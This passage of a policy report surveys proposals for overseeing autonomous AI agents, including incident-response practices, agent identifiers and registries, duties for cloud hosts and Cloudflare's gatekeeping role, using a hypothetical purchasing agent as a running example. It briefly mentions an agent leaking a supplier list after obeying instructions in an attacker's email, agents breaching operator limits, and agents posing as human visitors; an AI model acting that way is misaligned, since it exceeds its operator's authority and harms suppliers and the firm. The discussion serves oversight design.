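In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published separate advice on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

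The proposed practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, contacting affected parties and notifying the government. They also include verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. This step matters on platforms like Cloudflare's, where recovery code may restart an interrupted task without anyone's approval.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Read literally, this excludes a case where a purchasing agent leaks a supplier list because it followed instructions in an attacker's email. In the first hours after a leak, the firm might not know whether an attacker was involved, so it would be safer to follow the same steps either way.

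### Infrastructure outside the agent

Singapore and NIST mostly advise organisations on their own agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues, covers systems that operate between organisations. It compares them with HTTPS, the shared protocol that secures web traffic, and proposes systems for three purposes.

To support attribution, a company could bind an agent to a legal person, give it an identifier, or have someone certify a claim about it, for example that it can pay only approved suppliers. Certification is difficult for a persistent, composable agent because the certificate may become inaccurate if the company changes the model or the agent writes itself a new tool.

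Another purpose is to shape how agents interact. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, oversight layers that let a person or program intervene, and protocols for agents to communicate with each other. They also propose mechanisms for making commitments enforceable. For instance, a third party could hold the firm's payment until the paper arrives. A separate channel would let a supplier cut off a malfunctioning agent without closing the supplier's website to people, but an agent with a browser could still try to pass as a human visitor.

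The remaining purpose is to detect and remedy harm through incident reports and rollbacks. For example, a group of suppliers could agree that any order from an agent can be cancelled within an hour. The firm could then reverse a duplicate $480 toner order at no cost. However, suppliers would have to delay packing, and a dishonest buyer might reserve scarce stock and cancel at the last minute.

The proposal is a research agenda, and it includes no trials showing how much harm these systems would prevent. Adoption is also a problem. An identifier is of little use to the firm if no supplier checks it, and suppliers have little reason to check identifiers that few agents carry. Companies that already deal with both sides, such as payment networks and large hosts, can solve this more easily, and doing so gives them more influence over the rules.

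### Identifiers and registries

Proposals to register agents predate language models. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents wrote standards that gave each agent an identifier and a place in a directory. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) revived the idea and proposed an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it.

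For the purchasing agent, a register might list the host, a contact for complaints, the agent's status, and the date someone last confirmed that the firm still wanted the agent. The register would not have to publish the firm's name. Domain names offer a precedent. Registrars have to verify owners' contact details and remind owners each year to check them, but they have hidden many of these details from the public since the GDPR took effect in 2018.

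Some systems already in use help identify agents. IMDA cites Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard, which manage agents' identities within an organisation. On the open web, some agents sign their requests, and Cloudflare's BotBase lists hundreds of bots and agents. None of these systems would let a supplier look up a small firm's purchasing agent and find out who is responsible for it.

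A register would be more useful when an honest operator's agent malfunctions than against criminals, who could avoid being caught by staying off it. Most of the purchasing agent's failures in the earlier examples were malfunctions of this kind.

#### What developers already disclose

Public information about agents is still limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

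An earlier edition, from 2025, covered 67 agents and found external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%. The later edition found them for seven out of 30, but the editions covered different agents, so the higher proportion is weak evidence of a trend. Both count only what developers publish, so they miss any tests that companies keep private.

The index also covers finished products rather than the agents that small firms assemble on a host. A firm choosing a shopping agent could use the index to see which developers publish evidence, but would learn nothing from it about a purchasing agent the firm had assembled itself. For such agents, the host may be the only large company that can link the running software to a customer.

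### Duties for hosts

A host can stop any agent on its machines, even after the operator has disappeared, so hosts are an obvious party to impose duties on. At least five such duties are possible.

**Verifying operators.** A host could confirm the identity of an operator's contact before letting an agent spend money or publish under its account. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Verification would help a supplier reach the firm operating the agent, but a stolen identity could pass the check. It would also burden people who lack the right documents, so a host could exempt agents that only read public pages.

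**Keeping logs.** A limited log could record the agent's name, the customer's account, when the agent ran and which addresses it contacted. These records would usually be enough to trace an order to the firm, but not to explain it. Requiring hosts to store full conversations would make their records a target for thieves and governments, and could conflict with the limits on logging that Spain's data protection authority recommends.

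**Suspending agents.** If a supplier reports repeated false orders, the host could block the agent's requests to that supplier while the firm using the agent investigates. Suspending the whole agent would be faster in an emergency, but it could leave other orders half finished. A competitor might also file a false report to interrupt the firm's purchasing. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give customers reasons for many suspensions, such as those based on illegal content.

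The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity already requires larger cloud and content delivery companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A break-in at the host could qualify, but an agent ordering the wrong toner would not. A reporting duty specific to agents would need its own threshold, because reports of every failed or unwanted purchase would make the serious cases hard to find.

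**Handling orphaned agents.** A host could ask each operator once a year to confirm its agents, and block the agents' outgoing requests if nobody answers within 30 days. It should keep the data for longer, since an agent might be waiting for an annual tax deadline, or a supplier might need evidence. Asking about every agent would not work at the scale Cloudflare encourages. An operator with 10,000 agents would need almost 28 hours to confirm them all at ten seconds each. The host could instead ask only about agents that can spend money, publish or change other people's data.

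The duty to handle orphaned agents seems the easiest of these to justify, because it needs little personal information and addresses a problem that cheap hibernation may make worse. Existing practice with domain names also suggests that hosts could manage it.

#### Costs and ways around the rules

Fixed requirements burden small operators most. A day of paperwork for each agent would hardly trouble a bank, but it might lead the office-supply firm to abandon a useful agent or run it under an employee's personal account, which is the kind of credential sharing NIST wants to end. Duties based on what an agent can do would spare most small projects this burden.

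Some operators would move to less strict hosts or to their own computers. Those planning abuse would leave first, but hosts could lose honest customers too. NIST expects local agents to remain in use, even though many people believe that cloud services can offer stronger security.

Websites could discourage such moves by refusing agents from hosts that verify nobody. This would make the duties more effective but also give more power to the companies that filter websites' traffic.

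### Cloudflare's position on both sides

Cloudflare hosts agents and decides, on behalf of many websites, which automated visitors to admit. The company estimates that about a fifth of websites use its network. Observer reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in Cloudflare's data from June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has suggested that agents might one day pay a small amount each time they access something.

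Prince described Cloudflare as a broker on a call with investors in November, according to Observer. Cloudflare tells OpenAI when web pages have changed, which saves OpenAI the cost of repeatedly checking them. It also blocks AI crawlers by default for its own customers. Both services may be useful, but they give AI companies a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Cloudflare, which controls their access.

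Cloudflare says that website owners should set the terms for agents, and that companies running agents should deal with abusive users. In 2017, after ending service to a neo-Nazi website, Prince told employees that "no one should have that power". In 2022 Cloudflare said that it accepted more responsibility for material it hosts than for websites it only protects from attacks. It hosts the agents on its platform, which supports giving it duties of the kind described above.

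Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity in August 2025 shows the difficulty with its other role. Whichever company was right, Cloudflare made the accusation, judged it and enforced the result. It accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' restrictions, removed it from the list of verified bots and helped customers block the traffic. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of another company, Browserbase.

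Websites choose Cloudflare and can change its settings, and agents on other hosts can also use the signing method. Both limit Cloudflare's power, but many website owners will keep the default settings, and an agent's operator has no contract with those websites through which to object.

There is no evidence here that Cloudflare favours agents on its own platform. A regulator could test for this by requiring Cloudflare to publish how often it refuses verification to agents it hosts and to agents hosted elsewhere. If it refused 2% of its own and 20% of the others, the gap might have an innocent cause, such as better information about its own customers, but outsiders could ask Cloudflare to explain it. Cloudflare could also publish its verification criteria, let an independent body hear appeals, and accept registers run by other organisations.

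Governments may depend on the same companies. Singapore's government technology agency says in an IMDA case study that it controls its coding agents' access to tools partly through Cloudflare's MCP gateway. A rule restricting Cloudflare's role could therefore also affect how the government controls its own agents.

### The proposals applied to the purchasing agent

We inferred the results in the table from the contents of each proposal, assuming that every party follows it fully, because nobody has tested these proposals on such an agent.

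| Proposal and status | Would prevent | Would expose | Would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework from IMDA; voluntary guidance for the firm | The temporary worker's 400-dollar chair; actions that need approval when no reviewer is available | A forgotten agent; a manager who approves by reflex | A confidential price that a competitor has already read |
| Identity principles from Booth; voluntary guidance | Purchases with an old, stolen key | Which agent ordered Maria's paper, and for whom | A false account number in memory, if the payment is within the agent's permissions |
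| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA; voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of highly capable agents | A stopped agent resuming before anyone has fixed the fault | A serious breach of the firm's limits that nobody instructed | Small mistakes within those limits |
| Infrastructure from Chan and colleagues; research proposal | A lasting loss from duplicate toner, if the supplier supports rollbacks | Which firm is behind a disputed order | A bad order that nobody notices in time |
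| *The 2025 AI Agent Index*; research | Nothing directly | Missing safety information about a finished product | Every fault in the firm's self-assembled agent |
| Checks on orphaned agents; possible duty for hosts | Up to 2,000 dollars a month of spending after the firm closes | An operator who no longer answers | Mistakes by an agent whose operator still confirms it |
| EU NIS2 Directive; binding on larger hosts | Nothing directly | A serious break-in at the host | An unwanted order on a host that is working normally |
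| EU AI Act; binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Some unfair shift assignments, if the agent takes on that work | Missing risk management for that use | Ordinary purchases of paper and toner |
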